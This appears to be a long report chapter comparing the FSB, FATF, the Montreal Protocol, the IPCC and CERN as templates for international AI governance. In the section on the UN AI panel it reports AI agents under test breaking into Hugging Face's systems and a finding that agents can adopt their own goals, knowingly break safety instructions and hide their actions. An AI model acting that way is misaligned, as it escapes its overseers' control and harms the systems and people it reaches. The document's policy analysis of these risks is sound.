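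Members have also delayed the final part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, which limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce their capital requirements. The Committee postponed the original 2022 deadline by a year during the Covid-19 pandemic. The EU applied most of the rules in 2025 but put off those on trading risks. Britain moved its start date to 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19 per cent. After intense lobbying by the banks, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision proposed in 2024 to cut the increase to 9 per cent.

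Each delay gave other governments an excuse to delay too, because none wanted its banks to face higher costs than their foreign rivals. AI developers could use the same argument against safety rules. A poor Basel grade also did not bring the market penalties that grey-listing often does. A regulator may fine a bank for ignoring a FATF list, but not for trading with a European bank that benefits from a lenient rule.

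### A Financial Stability Board for AI

The G20, a group of major economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 in response to the same financial crisis. The FSB replaced a smaller forum and brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with the IMF and bodies such as the Basel Committee. Its members look for weaknesses that could spread through the financial system and ask the standard-setters to fill gaps in the rules. Each year the FSB also names the roughly 30 banks whose failure could do the most damage worldwide, and Basel rules require those banks to hold extra capital.

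In *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed an equivalent for AI. Their Geotechnology Stability Board would bring together national regulators and standard-setters to keep AI from destabilising world politics. Such a board could share reports of serious incidents and look for common weaknesses, such as thousands of companies relying on one faulty model.

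Governments could set up this kind of board quickly because it needs no treaty. Microsoft argues that formal treaties were more likely to succeed just after the Second World War, when states founded ICAO, and that governance today depends on overlapping formal and informal bodies. The United States and China already belong to FATF, the Basel Committee and the FSB, so they can evidently work together in such clubs.

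But the FSB depends on the powers of its members. Bank supervisors can demand confidential data, order banks to raise capital, and close failing banks. Central banks can lend in an emergency. Few AI regulators have comparable powers over developers. Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, no regulator can recall every copy.

An AI version of FATF's lists would need companies to do what banks do for FATF. The most plausible candidates are chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. They might refuse customers in a listed country if their own governments could fine them for supplying an unsafe project. Like the chip agreement that Belfield proposed, this would put much less pressure on the United States than on countries that import computing power, because the largest cloud companies are American and several of them develop frontier models themselves.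 FATF's reviews, like ICAO's audits, would also be too infrequent for AI, since FATF's last two reviews of Canada were about ten years apart.

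## The Montreal Protocol: phasing out a product with trade limits and a fund

FATF leaves banks to decide how to treat the countries on its lists. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, has firmer rules. Its members promised to stop trading certain chemicals with any country that did not join. It now has 198 parties, including every UN member state. By 2024 they had phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to a UN Environment Programme speech in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*.

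### The ozone problem

A layer of ozone high in the atmosphere shields the Earth from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. They are so stable that they can drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. CFC-11, one of the most common, stays in the air for about 50 years (Associated Press, 2018).

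Chemists proposed this theory in 1974, and the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols four years later, according to a short history by the OECD. In 1985 governments opened for signature the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs. Soon afterwards, British scientists presented evidence of a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

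CFCs spread throughout the atmosphere no matter where people release them, so protecting the ozone layer depends on countries' combined effort. Each country therefore had a reason to free ride on the others.

### Cuts with dates

The treaty limits what each country produces and consumes. It defines consumption by a simple sum:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

Officials can work this out from factory and customs records, without measuring what leaks from each refrigerator. They also weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. The limits apply to the total for a group of chemicals, so a government can begin with the cheapest cuts.

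The original text, published by EUR-Lex, went no further than halving CFCs from their 1986 level. Under the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), richer countries had to cut CFCs by 75 per cent from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses members agreed were essential. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay each step by ten years. The last general deadline for CFCs was 2010.

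### Trade bans against outsiders

Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of these products from non-members. But a non-member could continue trading if it kept to the limits and submitted data to prove it, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out. The ban therefore targeted countries that wanted to keep using CFCs, not every country that had failed to sign.

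An invented example shows how such a ban can change a government's decision. Suppose there are ten identical states, and joining the treaty costs each of them 4 units, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. Trade between a member and a non-member costs each side 1 unit per partner. If *k* of the other nine states have joined, the tenth state faces these costs:

Cost of staying out = *k*

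Cost of joining = 4 + (9 − *k*)

| Other states already in | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 | Stay out |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | Stay out |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | Join |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | Join |

A state gains by joining only once seven of the other nine have joined. The rest then join too, and none has a reason to leave. But no state wants to join first. For the treaty to work, each broken trade link must also cost a state more than about 0.44 units. Below that, even the last outsider would save money by staying out, because losing all nine links would cost less than the 4 units for joining.

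The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk of ratifying early. It could take effect only after at least eleven members had ratified it, and those members had to account for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A government that ratified early therefore did not have to cut CFCs or restrict trade until the treaty covered most of the market.

Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt that members will enforce them. The Montreal Protocol's bans were more credible because members' producers wanted protection from foreign rivals that could still sell CFCs. The bans seem to have influenced South Korea, an exporter of refrigerators and cars, which joined in 1992. Their effect is hard to isolate, though, because the treaty soon offered developing countries money as well.

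Members also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would face the same difficulty.

### A fund for the extra cost of switching

China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help others pay for the solution. In 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

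The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory changes its coolant, for example, it may need new equipment and training for its workers, and the fund can pay for those without paying for the whole factory. The Multilateral Fund says it also helps close chemical plants and trains customs officers. In July 2026 its board approved 43 projects in 22 countries, which the UN's industrial development agency will run at a cost of 14 million dollars. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* describes several of them, including a plan to help Ecuador's foam makers switch chemicals.

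Richer members pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of assessments, whereas the global health funds depend on pledges. The fund's board, the Executive Committee, has seven developing and seven developed countries, which first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so that neither donors nor recipients dominate, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*.

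The treaty also ties developing countries' obligations to the funding they receive. If a developing country cannot meet its targets because the funding is inadequate, it can notify the other members, who must consider the problem at their next meeting and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it before then. Donors therefore have a reason to keep paying if they want the phase-out to continue.

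Members provided the fund with a record 965 million dollars for 2024 to 2026. Their technical panel estimated that it would need between 1.230 and 1.692 billion dollars for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Governments negotiated the amount in Kigali in November 2026, under pressure from tight budgets at home. The panel expects the need to fall to between 600 and 700 million dollars for 2033 to 2035, as countries complete more of the work.

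### Tighter cuts without new ratification

Treaties are usually slow to change because each government must ratify the new text. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can change the size or date of a cut in a chemical it already controls without ratification, through an "adjustment". The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. An adopted adjustment binds all members, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

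Members must try for consensus first. As a last resort, an adjustment needs the votes of two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries voted, for example, the proposal would need 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a reluctant government knows that the others could outvote it.

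This is much stricter than ICAO's system, which lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies the others. Governments probably accepted the stricter rule because adjustments cannot add a new chemical. Adding one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The most important recent amendment, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. It could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By 2024, 160 of the 198 parties had ratified it.

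The trade rules put some pressure on countries that have not accepted the controls on a particular chemical, because the treaty treats them as outsiders for that chemical. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2003), for instance, banned trade in methyl bromide, a pesticide, with countries that had not joined the 1992 amendment controlling it.

### Industry experts as advisers

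Members need to know which cuts are practical before they agree on them. At least every four years, they review the controls with the help of expert panels. One panel assesses the science of the ozone layer, as the IPCC does for climate science. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines which alternatives work, what they cost and how soon companies could adopt them. Many of the experts on its committees come from the industries that use or make the chemicals.

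Fire-protection specialists helped phase out halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. They found that much of the halon released came from tests, training and leaks rather than firefighting. Users could cut those releases without waiting for a perfect replacement, and recycle existing stocks for important uses such as aircraft. Richer countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production.

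Experts employed by industry may also favour their employers' products or exaggerate how hard a change would be. Drawing them from several industries helps, because a company that uses a chemical wants a cheap replacement, even if its supplier would prefer to sell an expensive one. AI developers would bring useful knowledge to a similar panel, but fewer outsiders could check their claims about what is technically possible.

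### What happened when Russia missed its deadline

The 1987 treaty left members to decide later how to handle rule-breaking. Under the procedure they adopted in 1992, a committee of ten countries examines cases and recommends a response. A government can report its own difficulties in complying. Members may offer help, issue a caution or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in controlled chemicals.

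Russia tested this system in 1995, when it admitted it could not stop making CFCs by 1996. Its economy had collapsed, and it did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund because it was not classed as a developing country. Members recommended international aid, asked for regular progress reports and restricted most of Russia's CFC exports to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the restrictions, but it needed money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that would pay only with the committee's approval. With further help from donor governments, Russia closed its plants by the end of 2000, almost five years late.

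The procedure is often called non-punitive, but Russia had to accept conditions to get the aid. These conditions probably worked better than expulsion, which would have left Russia's factories running with no duty to report. But the delay let smugglers sell Russian CFCs in Western countries during the 1990s, and in 1997 members agreed to require licences for all imports and exports.

### The mystery of the missing CFC-11 decline

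Governments report their own production, and the treaty has no inspectors. According to those reports, members had stopped making CFC-11 by 2010, apart from small exempted uses. Old foam and cooling equipment would continue to leak the chemical, but the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year, and instead the decline slowed.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had risen despite the ban. Two research networks measured the amount of CFC-11 in the air at 13 remote stations around the world. Natural processes remove about 2 per cent of it each year, so if the air held 100 tonnes and the total fell by only one tonne in a year, someone must have released about one tonne. The full calculation also allows for yearly changes in winds and chemistry.

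Remote stations could show that there was a new source, but not its exact location. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were close enough to catch polluted air from eastern Asia. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matt Rigby and colleagues used wind data to trace this pollution. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

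The table shows the estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year, from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). NOAA is the US agency that runs one of the two networks.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Years of high emissions, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The ranges for world emissions overlap, but some of the uncertainty affects every year in the same way, so the researchers could estimate the increase more precisely, at 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes. They also had chemical evidence of new production. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually make CFC-12 at the same time. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013 and later fell, which leaks of CFC-11 from old foam would not explain.

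A campaign group's investigators visited China in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in foam making, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* Chinese authorities reported arrests and demolished production facilities. But their inspections found far smaller amounts of banned chemicals than the atmospheric data implied, according to the science news service idw.

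Emissions fell sharply in 2019, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the drop. Members had not suspended China's rights under the treaty. Once the Chinese government acted against the producers, public evidence and perhaps the wish to avoid further embarrassment seem to have been enough to bring emissions down. The lasting damage to the ozone layer is probably small if the reductions continue, although foam made with the illegal gas will leak it for years.

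This episode does not prove that the treaty enforces itself, though it is often presented that way. The rise had lasted about five years when scientists announced it, and they found part of the source only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Nobody could locate the rest because the monitoring networks had gaps. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports an increase in another controlled foam gas, and notes that regional estimates exist only for northeast Asia, India, western Europe and the United States. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, governments also faced a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and estimates based on atmospheric measurements, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

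### Was the ozone problem simply easier?

Sceptics argue that the treaty succeeded because a few companies made CFCs and could sell something else. DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue. It could also profit from replacements, which were newer and often more expensive. The United States government expected cuts to prevent so much skin cancer that they would be worth making even if other countries did little.

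Supporters of the treaty reply that many substitutes were not ready in 1987. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Once governments had set dates for the cuts, companies could invest in replacements knowing that the old product would disappear. Electronics firms found that they could clean some circuit boards with water, or change the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

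The Montreal Protocol also covers methyl bromide, which was harder to replace. Farmers used it to kill pests in soil, and alternatives often worked less well for crops such as strawberries. Richer countries were supposed to stop most uses in 2005, but American growers obtained exemptions for more than a decade afterwards. The treaty still reduced use of the chemical, but much more slowly. This suggests that deadlines and trade limits can encourage companies to find substitutes, but that governments will allow delays when the substitutes are poor.

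Companies replaced some ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs, which warm the climate, so members later had to restrict HFCs as well.

### What would play these roles for AI

The closest counterpart to the CFC producers would be the makers of advanced chips, who are even more concentrated. *International AI Institutions* notes that export controls at chokepoints in the chip supply can affect AI governance abroad without a new institution. A treaty could make access to chips and cloud services depend on membership, much as Belfield's chip agreement would. But the ten-country example unrealistically treats all states as identical. A ban on supplying nonmembers would put little pressure on the United States, which is also true of Belfield's plan. Chip makers would lose sales under a limit on compute, whereas CFC makers could sell replacements to the same customers.

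Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a treaty that would cap the compute used to train a model. He points out that a cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained within it. If each tonne of CFC had become more destructive every year, a fixed limit would likewise have allowed more and more damage. Members would need something like the Protocol's adjustments to tighten the cap quickly. Finke is mainly concerned with raising the cap once development is safer, and an AI treaty might need a procedure for changes in both directions.

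He also recommends letting a member withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. The Montreal Protocol requires a year. A short notice period might persuade nervous governments to join, but it would also weaken the trade incentive, since companies would be slower to invest in a market whose rules could change within months.

Substitutes are the hardest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy for AI. Specialised models could perhaps supply some of the benefits of frontier AI, such as help with drug design, at lower risk. They would be poor replacements for a company trying to automate most office work, or for an army that fears its rival will have something better. A fund could pay for poorer countries to use approved models instead of training their own, but it would struggle to set fair compensation because nobody knows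 what a country would give up by not building a more capable AI. The Multilateral Fund has an easier calculation, since it can compare the cost of two cooling systems.

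## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: agreeing on the evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses what scientists know about climate change. It sets no rules, and governments negotiate elsewhere about what to do. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels, by contrast, advise governments that have already agreed to phase out certain chemicals. A body like the IPCC is an attractive first step for AI because governments that would refuse inspectors might still accept a shared account of the evidence.

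### Governments as members, scientists as authors

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are the countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, currently 195. Their delegates decide by consensus and elect a bureau of 34 scientists to oversee each round of reports.

The IPCC does not pay the scientists who write its reports, so their universities and other employers in effect donate their time. The scientists assess published research instead of doing new experiments. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 papers and received 78,007 reviewer comments.

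The IPCC is cheap to run because it relies on volunteers. Its trust fund spends several million Swiss francs a year, largely on meetings and on travel for experts from poorer countries. The money comes from voluntary contributions, mainly from governments. There are no assessed contributions, so a large donor can stop paying without breaking any obligation.

### The making of one report

The IPCC's special report on climate change and cities shows how long the process takes. At a scoping meeting in 2024, experts drafted an outline, which governments approved along with a schedule and budget. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau members responsible for the report choose from these nominees and can add other experts known for their publications. They try to balance scientific views, regions, gender and experience.

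Under the IPCC schedule, experts had eight weeks from October 2025 to review the first draft, and experts and governments had another eight weeks from May 2026 to review the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who help make sure the authors take comments into account. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Governments are due to approve the summary in March 2027, more than two and a half years after they agreed on the outline.

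Governments discuss the Summary for Policymakers line by line and must agree on its wording, a process the IPCC calls "approval". They only "accept" the much longer full report, which means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC, 2024). Authors can still change the accepted chapters to make them consistent with the approved summary, but they must list those changes in writing.

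The IPCC's extensive review process still misses errors. The 2007 assessment included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which had no sound scientific basis. Governments had never discussed the claim line by line because it was in a chapter, not in the summary. The IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010 and later adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

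IPCC authors have to express uncertainty in standard terms, known as calibrated language. When they can estimate a probability, they use a likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale for confidence runs from "very low" to "very high". The rating depends on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. Authors can use this scale when they have no basis for a probability.

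Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, shows how the scales work together. The 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C and a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C, which leaves a probability of up to about a third that the true value lies outside that range. The assessment also gave a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper one. The upper limit is therefore less secure, which matters to a government planning for the worst case.

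Readers often misunderstand these terms. In surveys in 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem.

### Governments approve every line

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it makes governments accept the findings as their own. In 2021 all the governments present, including those of major oil exporters, approved the statement that "it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". A government that approved that sentence cannot easily dispute it in later climate negotiations.

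In April 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed material from a summary on ways to cut emissions so that they could all agree to it. The economist Robert Stavins had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation. He complained in an open letter that delegates would approve his section only after removing everything that made any one government uncomfortable, which meant deleting almost 75 per cent of the text. He suggested that the "Summary for Policymakers" would be more accurately titled "Summary by Policymakers". Governments also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared that others would use the charts against them in negotiations.

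The charts and Stavins's full chapter remained in the main report, so readers could still find the evidence there. Authors attend the approval session and can object to wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments can therefore remove an inconvenient finding much more easily than they can insert a false one. But many ministers and journalists read only the summary, so they miss findings that governments delete from it.

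Something similar to Berlin happened in 2023, when delegates spent a week on the summary that concluded the sixth assessment. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that succeeded in weakening it, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. *Politics of Approval*, a study of the process, points out that governments can also influence a report earlier, by electing the bureau, shaping the outline and nominating authors.

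Governments do not always support a report after approving its summary. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. Approval seems to make it harder for governments to deny the science, but it does not commit them to act on it.

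### A slow cycle and an American exit

A full IPCC assessment takes five to eight years. The sixth ended in March 2023, and governments planned to finish the seventh by late 2029. In 2025 they argued over its timetable. Many wanted the main reports ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others, including India and Saudi Arabia, said this would leave too little time for research from developing countries. Governments also argued about whether the outline of the physical science report should use the word "storyline" and include a separate chapter on monsoons, according to Third World Network, a group that follows the negotiations for developing countries.

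In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC has no treaty to leave, and every UN member is a member under its procedures. In practice, withdrawal means the government stops attending and paying. The United States has been one of the largest donors, so losing its money matters more to the IPCC than it would to an organisation funded by assessed contributions.

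American scientists can still take part, because observer organisations may nominate authors. A group of American universities formed an alliance in 2025 to nominate them. But no American delegation would have to agree to the next summary, so the US government could more easily dismiss it.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

France and Canada proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI in 2018, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, which did not write assessments like the IPCC's. In 2024 a UN advisory group also recommended a panel modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

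Unlike the IPCC, whose members are governments, the panel has 40 individual members, who write the reports themselves. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The secretary-general proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN has no power to review or approve their findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

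The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while 117 countries voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless has two American members, as well as two Chinese members. The United States repeated its general objection in September 2026, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel has no power to govern, but governments that want binding rules could use its findings to argue for them, which may be what Washington dislikes.

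The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July of that year, about three months after its members first met. The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation, for money and other help without which the panel could not have done its work. That is a small group of backers for a body meant to serve every UN member.

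According to the report, AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on one difficult mathematics test, for example, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel also found that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision, would follow their instructions. Its members affirmed "broad" agreement with the findings but did not have to endorse every point.

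No government could delete a paragraph, so the panel avoided a dispute like the one in Berlin and finished quickly. But governments also did not commit themselves to the conclusions. The panel went without much of the checking that the IPCC does, since it planned to consult outside experts more widely only after publication. The preliminary report mostly describes uncertainty in ordinary words, so readers cannot compare the strength of its findings as they can in an IPCC report.

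### A brief on AI agents

The AI panel can also publish short briefs between annual reports. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published an assessment of the incident on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The IPCC would barely have outlined a special report in that time.

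The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel considered it more worrying that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that humans would stay in control.

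The brief soon drew criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. They also asked why the panel had chosen this incident and objected that outsiders could see little of how it worked.

The AI panel did acknowledge the security failures, so the first criticism is partly about emphasis. But emphasis matters to a government deciding whether to fund technical research or make companies liable for damage. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and authors' replies. If the AI panel did the same, outsiders could see whether anyone had proposed a different explanation and why the authors rejected it. The panel could do this without giving governments a veto.

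### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the 96 experts who worked on the first edition, published in January 2025. Because a yearly report could not keep up with the field, they issued a shorter update that October. A second edition followed in February 2026.

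| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Volunteer scientists, chosen by the bureau | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly | Experts led by Bengio, with advisers nominated by governments |
| Who agrees the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The members, by broad consensus | The chair and writers |
| Main support | Voluntary contributions from governments | Three governments and a philanthropic organisation | The British government, which provides the secretariat |
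| Pace | Five to eight years for a full assessment | Yearly, with short briefs | Roughly yearly, with updates |

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including on how little outsiders can check companies' safety claims. The two projects are therefore less independent than they may appear, and when both reach the same conclusion, policymakers should not count it as two separate confirmations.

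The overlap would be easier to justify if the two did different jobs. The International AI Safety Report can go deeper into technical risks, while the UN panel also covers jobs, education, languages and human rights, and has members from many countries that were not at Bletchley. Neither is likely to cover much about military AI, because the UN panel's founding resolution excludes it and the International AI Safety Report leaves it out.

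### Evidence that companies hold

Climate scientists can use temperature records and satellite data from public agencies, but AI researchers often need information that belongs to the companies they are studying. *International AI Institutions* cites Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who argue that restricted access to data would make an IPCC for digital technology much harder to run.

The UN's AI panel found that companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. It also found that companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel's mandate is to assess existing research, so it cannot require developers to share their other results.

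This objection is much stronger for unreleased models than for AI's effects on society. Independent researchers can test released models and measure their economic effects with public statistics, without needing a company's permission. One study found that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel could compare these findings. It could also report that translation software had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

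Evaluating unreleased models would require access to their developers. The former UN official Gabriel Accascina proposes a small UN evaluation unit. He would invite AI companies to extend to it the voluntary testing agreements they already have with Britain and the United States. This would give other countries some independent assurance, but a company could still withhold its most worrying results or end the agreement. National laws requiring disclosure would be more reliable. The United States and China are best placed to pass them because companies there build almost all the leading general-purpose models.

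### Too little agreement to summarise?

*International AI Institutions* cites the AI policy researcher Huw Roberts, who points out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, whereas experts still disagree about some basic AI risks. If a panel reports only what all its members accept, it may leave out the possibilities that governments most need to consider.

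The IPCC never needed complete agreement to produce useful reports. Its first assessment, in 1990, put climate sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and its fifth, in 2013, gave the same range. Governments could still learn from the reports how much warming they might face and where scientists disagreed. The AI panel also has a mandate to document disagreement. In its preliminary report, the panel acknowledges that scientists do not yet know whether AI's productivity gains in individual tasks will raise growth across the economy, or how much AI increases the risk of an intentionally caused pandemic.

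AI researchers can also agree on which questions matter before they agree on the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed an international meeting that May, lists problems that need more research. Agreeing on priorities is weaker than agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but it could help governments decide what to fund.

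The IPCC's confidence scale would suit this situation better than its likelihood scale. Climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of measurements. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems escaping human control, so a figure such as "66 per cent" would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The panel could still tell governments that it has high confidence that some agents break their instructions, and low confidence in any estimate of how often this would lead to a catastrophe.

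## CERN: a laboratory owned by governments

The IPCC assesses research that others have paid for, whereas governments fund the research at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and own the laboratory itself. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), sends protons around a 27-kilometre ring at almost the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study the fragments.

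### Why European governments pooled their money

After the Second World War, the United States was building accelerators that no single European country could afford, and European physicists were leaving to work there. The physicist Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints two appeals for a shared laboratory. Louis de Broglie sent one to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949, and UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, passed the other as a resolution in 1950. Twelve governments signed CERN's convention in 1953, and it took effect the following year. The governments wanted to compete with American physics and to get countries that had recently been at war working together.

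In Barrett's terms, basic physics depends on a single best effort, because one good measurement serves physicists everywhere. Countries that pay nothing can read the results, so each has some reason to let others build the machines. The convention reduces this incentive by requiring countries that join late to help pay for equipment the others have already bought. Members also get votes, jobs and contracts that outsiders mostly do not.

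### One vote each, but very different bills

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Member states can withhold their own information, though, if they think sharing it would harm their security. The laboratory's staff may not take instructions from any government.

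CERN has 25 member states: 20 EU countries plus Britain, Israel, Norway, Serbia and Switzerland. Admitting another requires a unanimous vote. Each member has one vote on the governing Council and pays an assessed contribution roughly proportional to its national income. Members owed 1.23 billion Swiss francs in total for 2026, according to CERN's *Scale of the annual contributions of the Member States for 2026*. Germany owed 252 million and Estonia 2 million. Ten associate members, including India, Brazil and Ukraine, added 44 million. They can speak in the Council but not vote.

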